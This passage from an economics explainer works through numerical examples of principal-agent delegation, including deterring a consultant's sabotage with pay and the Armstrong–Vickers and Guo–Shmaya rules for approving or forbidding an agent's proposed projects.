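| 40% | 22.60 | 35 | 40 |

Each percentage point of risk is worth 1.31 units of output to the principal until deterrence becomes the better alternative. After that, she should never give up more than 40, because she could deter the consultant by paying 40 extra instead. She should give up at most about 6.9 units of output for a restriction that only halves the risk, from 10% to 5%.

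If a worst-case client allows for any unknown action with a private benefit of up to 40 and damage of up to 56, her best guarantee from inducing work is about −36. So she will not hire the consultant if she can keep him out, even if sabotage is almost impossible. But the client with a prior hires him and expects to earn at least 35.

However, the client with a prior relies on knowing how much the consultant could gain from sabotage. If it is worth 41 to him instead of 40, paying 65 no longer deters him. With *q* at 40%, she would then lose 1.40 on average, whereas paying 25 would have earned her 22.60.

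Suppose she thinks his gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80. Each increase in pay then deters some potential saboteurs, but she should not pay anything extra until *q* exceeds about 38%. At 50%, the best premium is 25.50. It deters about a third of potential saboteurs, so the probability of sabotage falls from 50% to 34%, and her expected profit rises from 9.50 to about 13.56. She accepts the remaining risk because deterring the other saboteurs would cost more than it saved.

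### Restricting choice when the options are unknown

Many principals cannot pay for results but can refuse permission. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal who can check the project the agent chooses but does not know which others were available. Its original example was a competition authority that can block a merger but does not know which other mergers the firm considered.

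The principal may gain by forbidding projects that would benefit her. Suppose the consultant can always offer a fashionable project worth 20 to the client. He may also have a plain one worth 60 to her, which he likes less. If she permits both, he offers the fashionable one and she gets 20. If she forbids the fashionable one, she gets 60 when the plain project exists and nothing otherwise. She should forbid it if the plain project exists with probability above one third.

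In a working paper of the same title, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) prove that the best rule permits a project only if its value to the principal reaches a minimum that depends on its benefit to the agent. When she does not count his benefit as part of her own payoff, the minimum rises with that benefit, because he would choose a project he likes very much over many others. She loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worthwhile, and he may then choose one that is much better for her.

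Their equation has a simple solution in one case. Suppose each project's value to the principal is uniform between −1 and 1, its benefit *u* to the agent is independently uniform between 0 and 1, and the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. She should then permit a project only if its value to her is at least

μ*u*/(4 + μ*u*).

| Average number of projects | Minimum value of a project the agent likes most | Share of beneficial projects she forbids |
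|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 12 | 0.75 | 54% |

The principal forbids more when the agent has more options, because he is then more likely to have a good alternative. Armstrong and Vickers prove this under some conditions on the distributions. If the agent's projects are given, their rule never permits one that would hurt the principal. But if he has to search for projects, she may permit some that are bad for her, since he would otherwise have too little reason to look. The published version also considers paying the agent to choose desirable projects.

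All of these rules require probabilities over the agent's projects. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, do without them and minimize the principal's largest possible regret. Both parties' payoffs from a project lie between 0 and 1, and both get 0 if it is rejected. If the principal must either approve or reject each proposal for certain, she cannot reduce her largest regret below 1/2. For example, if the agent proposes a project worth 1/2 to her and 1 to him, her regret could be 1/2 whether she approves it or rejects it, because he may be hiding a project worth 1 to her or he may have no other project.

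She can do better by approving some projects at random. If every project is worth at least 1/2 to the agent, she should approve any project worth at least 2/3 to her, and approve the others with probability 1/(2*u*), where *u* is again the agent's benefit. Among those others, a project worth 1 to him, the most possible, is approved only half the time, so he gains nothing by proposing it instead of a project that is better for her and would give him 1/2 for certain. This lowers her largest regret to 1/3.

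Letting the agent propose several projects lowers the principal's worst-case regret further, to about 0.17. If he proposes both his favorite and hers, she can keep him from getting his way by choosing between them at random instead of rejecting both. Guo and Shmaya show that two proposals are enough for this reduction.

The principal loses some usefulness under these rules even though no project in the model can harm her. Adding harmful projects would change little if she could recognize them, because she could reject them without regret.

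Randomization may also matter when the principal can only limit a numerical action, as with the earlier permission caps. A fixed cap does not help against a bias below one half if she judges it by the worst state instead of the average. In low states, the agent still overshoots by the full bias, and a cap tight enough to prevent this would cause a larger error in the highest state. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) therefore allows the principal to draw the set of permitted actions at random.

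A principal should not always give an agent complete freedom, even if he shares her payoffs, because his beliefs may differ from hers. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), she should delegate every possible decision to him only if she totally trusts him. Total trust means that whenever she learns he expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she then expects at least that amount too. A client who thinks her consultant overestimates risky investments does not totally trust him, but she could still let him choose her software.

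Approval rules are weakest when the client cannot see a project's harm at the time she approves it. Suppose 2% of proposals turn out to lose 20 on Guo and Shmaya's scale, however valuable they look. The client should then reject any proposal that looks worth less than about 0.41 to her, since the expected hidden loss is 0.4. If she cannot put a probability on hidden harm and judges each proposal by its worst case, she has to reject them all.
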